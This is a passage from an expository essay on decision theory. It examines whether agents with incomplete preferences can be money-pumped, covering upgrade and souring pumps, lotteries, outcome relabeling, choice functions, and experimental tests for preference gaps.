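| Refuse either offer | 1/3 | 2/3 | 0 | 4.67 | 5.33 |
| Accept either offer | 0 | 1/3 | 2/3 | 5.73 | 4.93 |
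| Accept B, and accept A+ half the time | 0 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 4.87 | 5.47 |

Accepting either offer lowers the expected score when love has the greater weight, because the agent ends up in music less often. If it accepts A+ only half the time, its chance of a music career stays at two in three and its one-in-three chance of A becomes a one-in-three chance of A+, so both expected scores rise.

Wentworth and Lorell generalize this to any "strongly incomplete" preferences, meaning that the agent prefers some option A to another option B but has no preference between a third option C and either A or B. They argue that a suitable random completion always moves some probability from a less preferred option to a more preferred one. If preferences are not strongly incomplete, one can sort the options into sets with no preferences inside them and a consistent ranking between them. Numbering the sets from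 worst to best gives a utility function. This function only ranks the options, so it does not tell the agent how to choose between lotteries, as expected utility theory requires.

The improvement also depends on which offers come up. If nobody ever offers A+ to a musician, the agent gains nothing by being willing to accept it.

### The gap or the trading rule

Thornley replied that the loss comes from the trading rule, not the gap. An agent with no gaps can make the same mistake. Suppose an agent uses only the money-leaning weighting, on which A+ scores 6.6, A scores 6 and B scores 4. Its preferences are complete, but if it trades only for what it prefers to its current career, it will refuse to trade A for B and so miss A+. It has to accept the worse career first to get the better one, as someone might have to pay a bus fare to collect a prize.

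Wentworth and Lorell recognize that agents sometimes have reason to do this. If many vegetarians were offering to trade sausage pizza for mushroom, John and David should want mushroom pizza to trade with, even though neither much likes it. Wentworth and Lorell suggest replacing the utility of each topping with its value given the trades that may follow. This value can change as time runs out or as the agent learns more, so they think the contract may have to specify a policy rather than a fixed set of preferences. They note that if John and David disagree about which offers are likely, there may be no probabilities that both find attractive, although the two might be able to make up for this by betting with each other.

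Thornley's alternative applies to whole sequences of trades. The agent rules out a sequence if another available one leads to a result that scores at least as high on every weighting and higher on at least one. It may choose arbitrarily among the rest. In the upgrade tree, the agent can't keep A, because trading twice leads to A+. It may either keep B or take A+, so it avoids the loss without preferring either. The rule implies Thornley's policy about options already turned down, so it also blocks the single-souring pump.

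An agent can follow this rule only if it foresees the later offer. Thornley concludes that an agent with this foresight can avoid the loss without filling its preference gaps. An agent without it may miss A+. Thornley compares this to failing to buy a lottery ticket that would have won, and concludes that the loss gives the agent no reason to change its preferences because it doesn't know what it missed.

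Someone other than the agent might still have a reason to fill the gaps. Wentworth and Lorell acknowledge that John and David are oddly inconsistent, since they think about the future when they sign the contract but not when they trade. Wentworth and Lorell suggest that this could describe a short-sighted agent whose preferences were shaped in advance by a designer or by evolution. Thornley accepts that a far-sighted designer might complete such an agent's preferences, but points out that money pumps are supposed to show instead that the agent itself would see a need to complete them.

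Thornley also argues that a designer would need to expect some trees more than others. Suppose the agent is equally likely to face the upgrade tree, where A+ comes after B, and its mirror image, where B+ at (11, 0) comes after A. A short-sighted agent cannot tell the two apart at node 1. It misses A+ in the first tree if it chooses A and B+ in the second if it chooses B, so committing it to either career leaves its chance of a miss at one half.

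But this covers only commitments about the first choice. A designer could instead commit the agent to accepting any upgrade offered at node 2. If the agent would otherwise toss a coin at every node, this raises its expected score from 5.125 to 5.25 on both weightings. So Wentworth and Lorell's argument still works for a short-sighted agent in this example. But an agent with foresight, which could see which tree it was in and planned to take whichever upgrade was available, would score 5.5 on both.

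The careers in the earlier table are a harder case for Thornley. When that agent gets its offer, chance has already determined its starting career, and the agent has not turned anything down. It can refuse B as an accountant, or A+ as a musician, without acting against a preference or violating the policy about rejected options. But a plan to refuse whichever offer it gets is worse on both weightings than the plan in the last row. To avoid the worse plan, the agent has to choose a plan before it knows where it will start, and then follow it. Doing so never goes against its preferences, but it requires the agent to consider possibilities that chance has since ruled out, which is a further departure from Decision-Tree Separability.

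### When the upgrade is uncertain

Wentworth's main objection to Thornley's rule was that agents rarely know in advance which trades they will be able to make. Thornley answered that an agent can treat an uncertain offer as part of a lottery. Suppose there is only a fifty percent chance that the rival firm will make its offer, which the agent would accept. Leaving A then means choosing an even lottery between A+ and B. The lottery has expected scores of 5.3 and 5.2, while A scores 6 and 4, so there is a preference gap between them and the agent may keep A.

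More generally, if the agent has a probability x of getting A+ and otherwise gets B, its expected scores are

- 4 + 2.6x with love at 0.4 and money at 0.6, where A scores 6;
- 6 - 1.6x with love at 0.6 and money at 0.4, where A scores 4.

The second expression is always above 4. The first is above 6 only if x is greater than 10/13, or about 0.77. An agent that is ninety percent sure of the offer therefore prefers to leave A, but the strict-preference rule would make it stay, which would be a mistake. At fifty percent, staying is not dominated, because no available plan leads to a lottery that the agent prefers to A.

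A critic in the same discussion argued that staying is dominated even then, because leaving sometimes turns out better and never worse. If the offer comes, the agent that left gets A+, which is better than A. If the offer does not come, the agent gets B, and it does not prefer A to B.

In reply, Thornley distinguished two principles. It is plausible that an agent should prefer one lottery to another if its result is at least as preferred in every case and strictly preferred in some. The critic needs a stronger principle, which also counts cases where there is a *gap* between the results. But when the offer does not come, A is better than B in one respect the agent cares about, namely money. The stronger principle also leads to cyclic preferences. Take a single coin toss, and suppose that the agent must prefer one prospect to another whenever it does better on one side of the coin and there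 is a gap on the other. It must then prefer

1. B to a lottery that gives B- on heads and A+ on tails;
2. that lottery to A;
3. A to a lottery that gives A- on heads and B+ on tails;
4. that second lottery to B.

Each step of the cycle compares a lottery with a guaranteed career, so the cycle doesn't depend, as the critic suspected, on matching up the cases differently from one comparison to the next. If the options are compared by expected scores, all four comparisons are gaps and the cycle never starts. An opponent of gaps could keep the stronger principle and blame the gaps for the cycle, but would first have to explain why an agent should ignore the way in which A is better than B.

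### Lotteries in the single-souring pump

Chance can also make the single-souring pump harder to avoid. Suppose that after trading away A, the agent must choose between two lotteries over A- and B.

| Option | Love 0.4, money 0.6 | Love 0.6, money 0.4 | Compared with A |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.00 | 4.00 | |
| 90% A-, 10% B | 5.26 | 3.84 | A preferred |
| 10% A-, 90% B | 4.14 | 5.76 | gap |

The agent has a gap between the two lotteries, so its preferences allow it to choose either. But the lottery that probably leads to A- is worse than A on both weightings. An agent that only avoided choosing A- itself after giving up A could still take this lottery, so Thornley's policy has to cover lotteries as well as final outcomes. The policy then rules out this lottery and allows the other.

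The protection has a limit. With an 80 percent chance of A-, the lottery scores 5.12 and 4.08, which leaves a preference gap between the lottery and A. The policy then allows the agent to trade A for the lottery, even though the agent will probably end up with A-, a soured version of what it gave up. On expected scores this is a reasonable gamble, because when love has the greater weight, a one-in-five chance of music is worth slightly more than the likely loss of money.

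Whether an agent with gaps should value lotteries by their expected scores is disputed. Suppose the agent could also teach music at (4.5, 4.5), which scores 4.5 on both weightings. It has a gap between teaching and accountancy (6 and 4), and another between teaching and music (4 and 6). An even lottery between accountancy and music has an expected score of 5 on both weightings, so if the agent values lotteries by their expected scores, it must prefer this one to teaching. That is odd, because the lottery will give it one of the two careers, and it prefers neither to teaching.

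Lederman (2023) argues in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* that an agent may reasonably refuse to value lotteries in this way. According to Negative Dominance, an agent prefers one lottery to another only if it prefers some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. Lederman proves that preferences structured like the love-and-money agent's cannot satisfy both this principle and Independence if the agent values lotteries over money alone, or love alone, at the expected amount. The usual approach, which represents gaps with a set of utility functions, keeps Independence and gives up Negative Dominance. Lederman develops a theory that does the reverse, and proves that it is consistent for agents that have a gap whenever one option offers more love and the other more money.

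The preferences for and against A in this section can be derived without the disputed method, from two weaker assumptions that Lederman keeps. The first is that lotteries over money alone are worth their expected amount. The second is that replacing a possible outcome with a better one improves a lottery. Suppose a lottery gives a 90 percent chance of A+ and a 10 percent chance of B. The agent prefers B to accountancy at (0, 6), so this lottery is better than one that gives a 90 percent chance of (0, 11) and a 10 percent chance of (0, 6). That second lottery is worth (0, 10.5), which is better than A.

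The same reasoning applies to the 90 percent chance of A- in the single-souring pump. The agent prefers (0, 16) to B, so its lottery is worse than one with a 90 percent chance of (0, 9) and a 10 percent chance of (0, 16). That second lottery is worth (0, 9.7), which is worse than A. With the best replacement for B, this method gives the same probability thresholds as expected scores, 10/13 for the upgrade and 5/6 for the souring. Below those thresholds it does not establish a preference either way, so someone who thinks the agent must give up A for a 50 percent chance of A+ needs a further principle.

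## Preferences that depend on what else was on offer

Suppose two accountants both end up at (0, 9). One never had a better offer, while the other turned down the same job at (0, 10) and so gave up a unit of money for nothing. Both outcomes count as A- in the pumps. A defender of preference gaps can reply that the outcomes are different, and that an agent may have a preference gap between music and the first outcome while preferring music to the second.

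Write A-(A) for "A- when the agent could have kept A". The single-souring tree then changes as follows.

| | Original label | New label |
|---|---|---|
| Node 1 | Keep A, or take B and go on | Keep A, or take B and go on |
| Node 2 | B or A-: gap | B or A-(A): B preferred |
| What the agent predicts | It might take either | It would keep B |
| What node 1 amounts to | A, or a choice that may end with A- | A or B: gap |

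The agent can now leave A safely. Minimal Unidimensional Precaution no longer forbids this, because it applies only if the agent does not prefer B to A-, the soured career. The agent still violates Completeness, because it has a preference gap between A and B, and another between B and A- when A was never available.

### How much the agent has to mind

In the example, the new label stops the pump only if the agent minds the wasted money enough to consider A-(A) worse than plain A- by more than 2⅓ units of money, which is over twice what it lost. This is because its gap between music and accountancy closes when accountancy is worth less than (0, 6⅔).

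If the exploiter takes only half a unit, the agent's aversion must be worth more than 2⅚ units for it to be sure of escaping, because avoiding a smaller loss requires a stronger aversion. An agent whose aversion is worth 2½ units escapes the first pump but may not escape the second. If it doesn't, it ends with a career that it values no more than (0, 7), mostly because of its own aversion.

An aversion worth 3⅓ units protects the agent against every souring of A, but not against pumps with higher stakes. If the careers were (0, 100) and (100, 0), and the exploiter took one unit, the aversion would have to be worth more than 32⅓ units.

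Gustafsson considers an agent with an overriding preference not to be money pumped. This preference would protect the agent at any stakes, but it leads to odd choices after a surprise. Suppose the agent has traded A for B, and someone unexpectedly cuts its music career to (1, 0). The agent would rather keep that career than return to accountancy at (0, 9), only because it could once have had (0, 10).

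### Rome, the mountains and the last apple

A preference is option-dependent, or menu-dependent, if it varies with what else is, or was, available. Some preferences of this kind look reasonable. Broome's best-known example comes from *Can a Humean be moderate?* (1993), which discusses whether rationality restricts what people may prefer. Maurice prefers staying at home to visiting Rome, and visiting Rome to mountaineering. But if his only options were staying at home and mountaineering, he would go mountaineering, because he doesn't want to look like a coward.

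If staying at home is a single outcome, Maurice's preferences form a cycle. Mamou (2018), in *Rational Preferences and Reindividuation of Relevant Alternatives in Decision Theory*, shows how splitting it in two removes the cycle:

home instead of Rome ≻ Rome ≻ mountaineering ≻ home instead of mountaineering.

Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, describes a dinner guest who politely leaves the last apple in the basket but takes an apple when there are two. This violates standard consistency conditions on choice, because adding a second apple makes the guest switch from taking nothing to taking the first apple. Sen argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without looking at something beyond them, such as the person's aims or values.

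Maurice and the guest both respond to the alternatives available when they choose. This makes no difference at node 2, where an agent that has given up A can choose only between A- and B, just like an agent that started with B and never had a chance of A. If their preferences depend only on what is available now, both agents have the same preference gap between A- and B.

Bossert and Suzumura's (2008) formal treatment of manners, *External Norms and Rationality of Choice*, has the same limitation. It represents a norm as a list of pairs, each containing a set of available options and an option that one must not choose from that set. Such a list can forbid taking the apple when the only alternative is nothing. It can forbid taking A- when the only alternative is B, but then it also forbids this to agents who never had A.

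To change node 2, the agent's preferences have to depend on options it has already refused. Another of Sen's examples doesn't help here. Someone would accept an acquaintance's invitation to tea, but stays at home if the acquaintance offers a choice of tea or cocaine, because the offer of cocaine reveals something about the host. In a money pump, the agent knows the whole tree from the start, so it learns nothing new when the offer of A- arrives.

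Gustafsson discusses a closer parallel from Mark Machina. A mother has one treat and two children, Abigail and Benjamin. She is indifferent about which of them gets it, but would rather toss a coin than decide herself. Once Abigail has won the toss, the mother prefers to give her the treat, so her preference depends on a toss that is already over. Gustafsson allows that this preference may be rational, but attributes it to a difference between the outcomes, because after the toss only Abigail would get the treat fairly.

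The past can therefore matter if it makes one of the remaining outcomes unfair, or worse in some other way that a rational person may care about. Whether relabeling saves the love-and-money agent depends on whether a rational person may consider an outcome worse because they paid for nothing.

### The same move in the other pumps

The agent might mind ending with a worse version of what it started with, or with a worse version of anything it turned down. These two aversions have different effects in the longer trees. The table covers an agent that starts with A, uses the precautionary form of backward induction, and minds enough to close the relevant preference gaps.

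| Pump | Minds a worse version of what it started with | Minds a worse version of anything it turned down |
|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | Ends with A or B | Ends with A or B |
| Dual-souring | Ends with B | Ends with A or B |
| Precaution | Ends with B | Ends with A or B |
| Upgrade | Ends with B or A+ | Ends with B or A+ |

In the dual-souring pump, B- is not a worse version of A, so the narrower aversion doesn't remove the preference gap between A and B-. Keeping A could then lead to B-, while taking B leads safely to B, so a cautious agent takes B. The wider aversion makes both branches safe.

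In the precaution pump, the agent normally has to pay at node 1. With the narrower aversion, precaution still requires it to take B at node 3. But it now prefers B to both soured accountancy offers, so it takes B instead. It still has to accept A- if its aversion is worth less than 1⅓ units of money, may accept or refuse between 1⅓ and 2⅓, and must refuse above 2⅓.

This escape does not depend on options the agent has already refused. When the exploiter offers A- or A--, the agent could still keep A by refusing every offer. A preference that depends only on what is available now can therefore block the precaution pump, even though it cannot change node 2 of the single-souring pump.

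Relabeling does not help the agent in the upgrade pump, where the mistake is to keep A and miss A+. An agent that foresees the upgrade already has reason to leave A, and an agent that does not foresee it cannot know that it is choosing "A when A+ was available".

### Limits on relabeling

Unrestricted relabeling can remove any cycle of preferences. The dean's job candidate, for example, has cyclic preferences over the three posts. The cycle disappears if a full professorship instead of an associate one counts as a different outcome from a full professorship instead of an assistant one, and likewise for the other posts. There are then six outcomes, each appearing in only one of the three comparisons. Gustafsson objects that without some restriction on relabeling, a requirement such as the ban on cycles would be compatible with any sequence of choices.

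*Can Redescriptions of Outcomes Salvage the Axioms of Decision Theory?* (Baccelli and Mongin, 2021) raises a similar problem about Sen's examples. One standard condition requires that an option chosen from a large set still be chosen from any smaller set that contains it. If each option's label records what else was in the set, the two sets share no options, and the condition holds only because it has nothing to apply to.

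Gustafsson's restriction, the Principle of Individuation by Rational Indifference, treats two final outcomes as the same if and only if rationality requires indifference between getting one for certain and getting the other for certain. Broome had proposed distinguishing outcomes if and only if rationality permits a preference between them. The two proposals differ if some outcomes are so unlike each other that rationality requires a preference gap between them. Broome's principle would treat these as the same outcome, which Gustafsson finds implausible.

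Gustafsson's principle allows a distinction between Maurice staying at home as a coward and staying at home without cowardice, but not one based merely on which trip he turned down, because Gustafsson thinks a rational person would be indifferent to that. "Home instead of Rome" is therefore redescribed as "home, and not a coward". Someone could face a choice between this and mountaineering, so a money pump can test Maurice's preference between them.

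We can't use the principle to settle the case of the love-and-money agent until we know whether rationality requires indifference between A- and A-(A). If it does, they count as the same outcome, and the preference gap at node 2 returns.

### Is it irrational to mind having paid for nothing?

Gustafsson argues that it is, in his discussion of what he calls the Fine-Grained Approach to sticking to a plan. On this approach, an agent that has adopted a plan prefers to follow it, and the description of each final outcome includes whether it did. At node 2, an agent that planned to keep B would compare "B, as planned" with "A-, contrary to plan". Gustafsson replies that having adopted a plan is not in itself a reason to follow it once the original reasons for it no longer apply.

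He adds that the candidate with cyclic preferences, leaving the plan aside, would rather deviate from it, and already had this preference when adopting it. This does not apply to preference gaps, because the love-and-money agent has never preferred A- to B. A wish to follow its plan would therefore decide a choice that its other preferences leave open, without overriding any of them.

Gustafsson again argues that A is a sunk cost at node 2, this time in reply to an agent that minds being money pumped for its own sake. He denies that ignoring this cost conflicts with the Principle of Unexploitability, because if one prefers more money, it is irrational to pay for what one could still keep for free, but not necessarily for what one can no longer have for free.

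This argument begs the question against anyone who rejects Decision-Tree Separability, but that person does not need to relabel outcomes. Relabeling is more useful to someone who wants to keep Separability, because if A-(A) is a separate outcome, the agent can reject A-(A) by comparing only outcomes it can still reach. Gustafsson replies to this person with a claim about what is worth caring about, which he acknowledges goes beyond a purely formal decision theory.

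The claim is open to dispute, because someone might care about being a dupe in the same way that Gustafsson allows Maurice to care about being a coward. Gustafsson could answer that being a dupe is bad only because of the lost money, whereas cowardice is bad whatever the trips are like. But someone who minds having paid for nothing denies that the lost money is all that is bad about being a dupe, and the principle of individuation does not show that they are wrong.

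The sunk-cost argument is weaker still in the precaution pump, because the agent has not yet lost A when it decides whether to pay. Gustafsson anticipates a similar objection about the Upfront Money Pump, and replies that the candidate can predict losing the full professorship and should treat it as a cost that *will* be sunk. The love-and-money agent can likewise predict losing A, but only if precaution would make it take B at node 3. Someone who doubts precaution can therefore say that the agent can still keep A and has an ordinary reason not to pay for it.

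Even if it is irrational to mind having paid for nothing, it might not follow that A- and A-(A) are the same outcome. Suppose someone irrationally prefers x to y and would pay to get x. Schwarz, in *Baccelli and Mongin (and others) on redescribing the outcomes*, objects that Gustafsson's principle gives x and y the same utility, so it implies that this person violates expected utility theory by paying for x. Schwarz thinks it is more accurate to say that they act correctly on an irrational desire. Similarly, an agent that minds having paid for nothing acts correctly on its preferences when it keeps B. A critic can still call the aversion irrational, but the pump does not exploit the agent's preference gap.

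### Comparisons that no choice could offer

Node 2 offers a choice between B and A-(A), but no choice could offer both A-(A) and plain A-, because either the agent could have kept A or it could not. Gustafsson calls preferences non-practical if they compare prospects that nobody could choose between. The relabeling reply works only if the agent is not indifferent between A- and A-(A). No choice could test this directly, but one can infer it from other comparisons. If the agent has a gap between B and plain A- but prefers B to A-(A), transitivity rules out indifference between the two versions of A-.

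The same problem arises for Maurice, since he can never face a choice between mountaineering and "home instead of Rome". Broome uses this problem against "moderate Humeans", who hold that no single preference is irrational but that some combinations are. Broome argues that if they allow unrestricted relabeling, they must accept that rationality does not constrain practical preferences at all. Mamou disagrees, on the grounds that decision theory starts from a description that is supposed to include everything the agent cares about. On this view, we need a separate theory to judge whether the description is a good one.

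James Dreier proposes a test of whether Maurice's apparent cycle is rational. Maurice passes if he can imagine choosing between mountaineering and "home instead of Rome" and would prefer the latter. But Mamou describes Mauricette, who makes the same choices for a different reason. She prefers skiing in the mountains to staying at home, and Rome to the mountains. She stays at home rather than go to Rome because knowing that she could have stayed would make her homesick there. She need not prefer any version of home to the mountains, so she can fail Dreier's test even though her choices seem as reasonable as Maurice's.

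A defender of gaps could avoid comparisons that no choice could offer by saying that the agent minds something more ordinary about A-(A), such as embarrassment. But embarrassment can accompany a career whether or not the agent ever turned down a better one. An exploiter can therefore treat it as one more thing the agent cares about, like love or money, and look for smaller sourings or higher stakes at which the gap remains despite the embarrassment. If the agent minds only the bare fact that it could have kept A, the exploiter can't do this, but the defender has to explain why that fact should matter so much.

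## Reading preference off a choice function

Relabeling changes the agent's options. A defender of preference gaps can instead leave the options alone and look at how preferences lead to choices. Decision theorists describe this with a choice function, a rule that gives the options the agent may choose from each set. Economists call it a choice correspondence when it can give several options.

One familiar rule is to choose an option that is at least as preferred as every other option in the set. An agent with a gap between A and B can't follow this rule when those are its only options, because neither is at least as preferred as the other. A weaker rule lets the agent choose any option unless it prefers another available option to that one. Van Hees and colleagues call the options selected by the first rule optimal and those selected by the second maximal. The weaker rule gives the love-and-money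 agent the following choice function.

| Available options | The agent may choose | Why |
|---|---|---|
| A, A- | A | It prefers A to A- |
| A, B | A or B | Gap |
| A-, B | A- or B | Gap |
| A, A-, B | A or B | It prefers A to A-, but prefers nothing to A or B |

If only A- and B are available, the agent may choose either. Adding A rules out A- but not B.

### Properties alpha and beta

Sen named two consistency conditions that help describe this pattern. Under property alpha, an agent that may choose an option from a set may also choose it from any subset that contains it. The love-and-money agent satisfies alpha, because removing options cannot add one that the agent prefers.

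Under property beta, if an agent may choose either of two options from a set, then when more options are added, it may still choose either of them or it may choose neither. The love-and-money agent violates beta because it may choose either A- or B when they are the only options, but once A is added, it may still choose B and may no longer choose A-.

If an agent has complete and transitive preferences, adding a new option never rules out just one of two options it could previously choose. If the agent may choose either X or Y from some set, it prefers neither to the other, and since it has no preference gaps, it must be indifferent between them. It therefore prefers a new option to both or to neither. This last step fails for the love-and-money agent, which prefers A to A- but not to B.

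*Asymmetric Dominance, Deferral and Status Quo Bias in a Theory of Choice* (Gerasimou, 2012) sets out two classic results that describe such an agent more precisely. Kenneth Arrow showed that an agent chooses as if it maximized a utility function if and only if it can always choose something and satisfies the Weak Axiom of Revealed Preference. The axiom requires that if the agent may choose X but not Y from one set, it must not choose Y from any set that contains X. The love-and-money agent violates the axiom because it may choose B but not A- from the set of three, yet may choose A- when B is the only alternative.

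Thomas Schwartz showed that an agent's choices fit the weaker rule, for preferences without cycles, if and only if the agent can always choose something, satisfies alpha, and satisfies an expansion condition: if it may choose an option from each of several sets, it may also choose that option from all of them combined. So the love-and-money agent's choices still follow a consistent pattern, though a looser one than a utility maximizer's.

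### Which set does the agent choose from?

The naive agent loses money in the single-souring pump because it applies this rule again at each node. An agent that applies its choice function once, to the outcomes of whole plans, excludes A-. At node 2, where only B and A- are left, the same function allows A-.

The two methods disagree because beta fails. Suppose an agent satisfied both alpha and beta, and had reached node 2 on its way to B, which it was allowed to choose at the start. By alpha, it is still allowed to choose B. If it were now also allowed to choose A-, then by beta it would have been allowed to choose A- at the start, but it was not. For such an agent, an option excluded at the start stays excluded as long as the agent can still reach something it was originally allowed to choose, so it makes no difference whether the agent decides once or at every node.

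Without beta, options can come back in the other pumps too.

| Pump | Allowed at the start | Excluded at the start | Allowed again at the last node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single-souring | A, B | A- | A- |
| Dual-souring | A, B | A-, B- | A- on one branch, B- on the other |
| Precaution | A, B | A-, A--, B- | B- |
| Upgrade | B, A+ | A | none |

The upgrade pump poses no problem because the agent gives up A in the first trade. In the precaution pump, applying the choice function once to the whole tree excludes A-, the payment that the agent must make at node 1 according to Gustafsson's argument.

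A choice function therefore does not by itself protect an agent from the single-souring pump, because the agent also needs a rule about which set to apply it to. The agent could consider the whole tree at the start and then carry out its plan. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, an online post about Gustafsson's argument against cyclic preferences, calls looking at the full tree an obvious strategy. This strategy suits the love-and-money agent better than the dean's job candidate. In the dean's original scheme, for each of the four possible results, the candidate prefers another available one, so the rule does not allow them to choose anything.

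The agent could also include in the set any option it has already turned down, even though that option is no longer available. At node 2 it would then apply the function to A, A- and B, exclude A-, and keep B. This is Thornley's policy, expressed as a rule about sets.

Either method makes the agent's choice at node 2 depend on A, which the agent can't reach from there, so both conflict with Decision-Tree Separability. Someone who accepts that principle will say that the relevant set at node 2 contains only A- and B. The appeal to choice functions then leaves the argument about the second trade unchanged.

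Gerasimou proposes a different function, which would keep the agent out of the single-souring pump. It is meant to explain the attraction effect, which Huber, Payne and Puto reported in 1982. When people choose between two options that are each better in one respect, adding a decoy that is worse in every respect than only one of them makes people more likely to choose that option. Under Gerasimou's rule, an agent may choose an option only if the agent prefers no available option to it *and* prefers it to at least one of them. An agent with no preferences among the available options may choose any of them.

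A- is a decoy for A. The rule allows only A from the set of A, A- and B, because B is not preferred to anything in that set. An agent that applied the rule to the whole single-souring tree would therefore stay in accountancy. But the dual-souring tree also contains B-, which is a decoy for B, so the agent may aim for either career. If it aims for B, it then faces only A- and B, and the rule allows both. The rule also violates alpha, since removing B- from the set of four would stop the agent from choosing B. The rule may describe how people shop, but it is hard to see why a rational agent should treat an inferior offer as a reason to keep A.

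### Can an agent that has to choose have gaps?

At node 2 the agent must either keep B or take A-, and one might say that its choice shows which option it regards as at least as good as the other. If preferences are nothing more than choices, an agent that always chooses cannot have preference gaps. Lederman contrasts psychological preferences, which are naturally taken to be incomplete, with revealed preferences, which are not.

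Suppose we define "X is at least as preferred as Y" to mean that the agent may choose X when only X and Y are available. Any agent that can always choose something from a pair then has complete preferences by definition. The love-and-money agent now counts as indifferent between A and B, and between B and A-. But it still prefers A to A-, because it may choose only A from that pair, so its preferences are now complete but no longer transitive.

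This does not help anyone who wants to defend expected utility theory, which needs both axioms. Wentworth and Lorell make the same point with pizza toppings. If having no preference meant having equal utility, anchovy would have the same utility as both mushroom and pepperoni, though John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. The agent is no better off either, since it can still make the same two trades and lose the same unit of money.

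One could restore transitivity by treating A and A- as equally good too, but the indifference would then spread. Donald Davidson and Jacob Marschak warned in 1959 that interpreting every inconsistent choice as indifference would "probably make indifference all-pervasive". In the careers example, gaps link (0, 10) to (10, 0), (10, 0) to (0, 7), (0, 7) to (7, 0), and (7, 0) to (0, 5). With enough such steps, the agent would count as indifferent between a money score of ten and a money score of one. *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024) quotes the 1959 warning and grants the danger, but argues that analysts can avoid it if a theory limits which options they may treat as equally good.

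The definition also leaves out how the agent made its choice. *Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) objects that forced comparisons treat a choice made under conflict as if it expressed the same endorsement as a decisive judgment. An agent that keeps B because of a coin toss has not endorsed B over A-, and may well take A- next time.

### Detecting a gap from outside

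A behaviourist could accept all this and ask what observable difference a gap makes. For a single choice, the answer is none, as Mandler (2009), in *Indifference and incompleteness distinguished by rational trade*, points out. Sequences of choices are more informative. Thornley describes a test for an observer who already knows that the agent prefers A+ to A:

1. Offer the agent a choice between A and B. Suppose it takes A.
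2. Offer it B in exchange for A. Suppose it accepts. If it never acts against a strict preference, it prefers neither to the other.
3. Offer it A+ in exchange for B. An indifferent agent would accept, so if the agent refuses, it has a gap.

The love-and-money agent may refuse, since it has a gap between A+ and B. It may also accept, so a single acceptance proves nothing and the observer may have to repeat the test. The test also requires the agent to believe that each offer is the last. If it knew all three were coming, it might take A at first only as a step towards B, and the observer would have seen a single decision to end up with B.

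*The Myth of the Indifference Curve* (Mandler 2025) goes further and uses sequences of trades to distinguish indifference from gaps. It defines an agent as indifferent between two options when the agent prefers the same things to both and prefers both to the same things. A and B don't qualify, because the agent prefers A+ to A but not to B. Mandler shows that this definition is equivalent to one about trades, under which an agent is indifferent between two options when exchanging one for the other can never turn a harmless sequence of trades into a harmful one. On this account, the single-souring pump separates a gap from indifference, since trading A for B is harmless by itself but becomes harmful if the agent later trades B for A-.

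One can also look for gaps by comparing choices from different sets. Eliaz and Ok (2006), in *Indifference or indecisiveness?*, dispute the common belief in economics that revealed preferences must be complete. They replace the Weak Axiom with a weaker condition and show that an observer may then be able to tell indifference from indecisiveness. In the careers example, the sign of indecisiveness is that beta fails, because A- and B are both allowed when they are the only options, but adding A rules out A- and not B. *Indecisiveness and stochastic choice* (2022) applies Eliaz and Ok's method to people whose choices vary randomly from one occasion to the next.

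### What small changes prove

All these tests assume some form of transitivity. The coffee drinker who cannot taste a difference of one lump of sugar, but prefers three lumps to one, has no gaps. But if we put three lumps in place of A, two in place of B and one in place of A-, the coffee drinker's choice function is identical to the love-and-money agent's. Offered one lump or two, or two or three, the coffee drinker may choose either cup, but offered all three cups, they may choose only two lumps or three. So we cannot tell from choices among these sets whether the person choosing has a gap or intransitive indifferences.

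Van Hees and colleagues work out exactly how much transitivity the tests need. They distinguish three small changes to A. In each case the agent has no strict preference between A and B, and the question is whether this is because of a preference gap.

| Change to A | Observation | Condition needed to infer a gap |
|---|---|---|
| Slight improvement | The agent does not prefer the improved A to B | If X ≻ Y and Y ∼ Z, then X ≻ Z |
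| Slight worsening | The agent does not prefer B to the worsened A | If X ∼ Y and Y ≻ Z, then X ≻ Z |
| Neutral variant, exactly as good as A | The agent prefers the variant to B, or B to the variant | If X ∼ Y and Y ∼ Z, then X ∼ Z |

In their example of a neutral variant, a music lover enjoys two Bob Dylan concerts equally and has no preference between the first concert and a performance of *Tristan und Isolde*. But she prefers the second concert to the opera, because Dylan sang a particular song that night. If indifference is transitive, she cannot be indifferent between the first concert and the opera, so she must have a preference gap between them.

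In each case, the listed condition is necessary and sufficient for the inference. A different condition, Suzumura consistency, is enough to show that there is a gap somewhere among the three options, but not where. It forbids a chain of weak preferences from X to Y if the agent strictly prefers Y to X. The coffee drinker violates it, because they weakly prefer one lump to two and two to three, but strictly prefer three to one.

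Van Hees and colleagues draw two conclusions about rational choice. First, an observer who knows only the results of such a test cannot rule out that the agent has the coffee drinker's kind of ranking, which is complete and has no cycles of strict preference. Such a ranking always has an optimal option, so the test does not show that optimal choice is impossible. Second, an agent that has a gap but is Suzumura consistent can still meet a standard that falls between choosing an optimal option and choosing a maximal one. They add that Suzumura consistency prevents money pumps because it rules out cycles containing a strict preference. They infer that small-change arguments may reveal a problem for rational choice only if the ranking is complete.

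The claim about money pumps is true only of those in which the agent weakly prefers each new option to the one it gives up. The love-and-money agent is Suzumura consistent. Its only weak preference between different options among A, A- and B is for A over A-, so no chain of weak preferences leads back from A- to A. It can still trade A for B and then B for A-, because each trade is across a preference gap. The coffee drinker can likewise go from three lumps to two and then to one. Because the two agents have the same choice function, they are open to the same loss, and the single-souring pump gives no reason to think that the complete ranking is more troublesome than the one with gaps.

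Transitivity may be as doubtful an assumption about real people as completeness. *Ever since Ellsberg* (2026) reports departures from both in the same experimental data, and notes that the usual models of choice under uncertainty relax only one of them. So someone who fails a small-change test could have preference gaps, intransitive preferences, or both.

### Experiments that let people choose more than one option

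Experimenters have tried to find gaps more directly. In *Revealed Incomplete Preferences*, Nielsen and Rigotti (2022) asked people about monetary gambles, used their choices to estimate their preferences, and paid them according to the estimates rather than the choices. They found that 39 percent of subjects expressed incomplete preferences, as distinct from indifference. The level of incompleteness was about the same when the odds were objective, so Nielsen and Rigotti attribute most of it to imprecise tastes rather than uncertainty about probabilities.

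Bouacida (2021), in *Identifying Choice Correspondences*, reached a different result with paid tasks such as addition and spell-checking. Most experiments make people choose one option, which hides any others they would have taken just as willingly. Bouacida let 214 subjects choose as many of the available tasks as they liked, sometimes with a bonus of up to one cent for choosing more, and then selected one of their choices at random. About 54 percent of the choices included more than one task. But allowing for incomplete preferences explained no more of the choice patterns than the standard model did, and Bouacida concludes that indifference was widespread.

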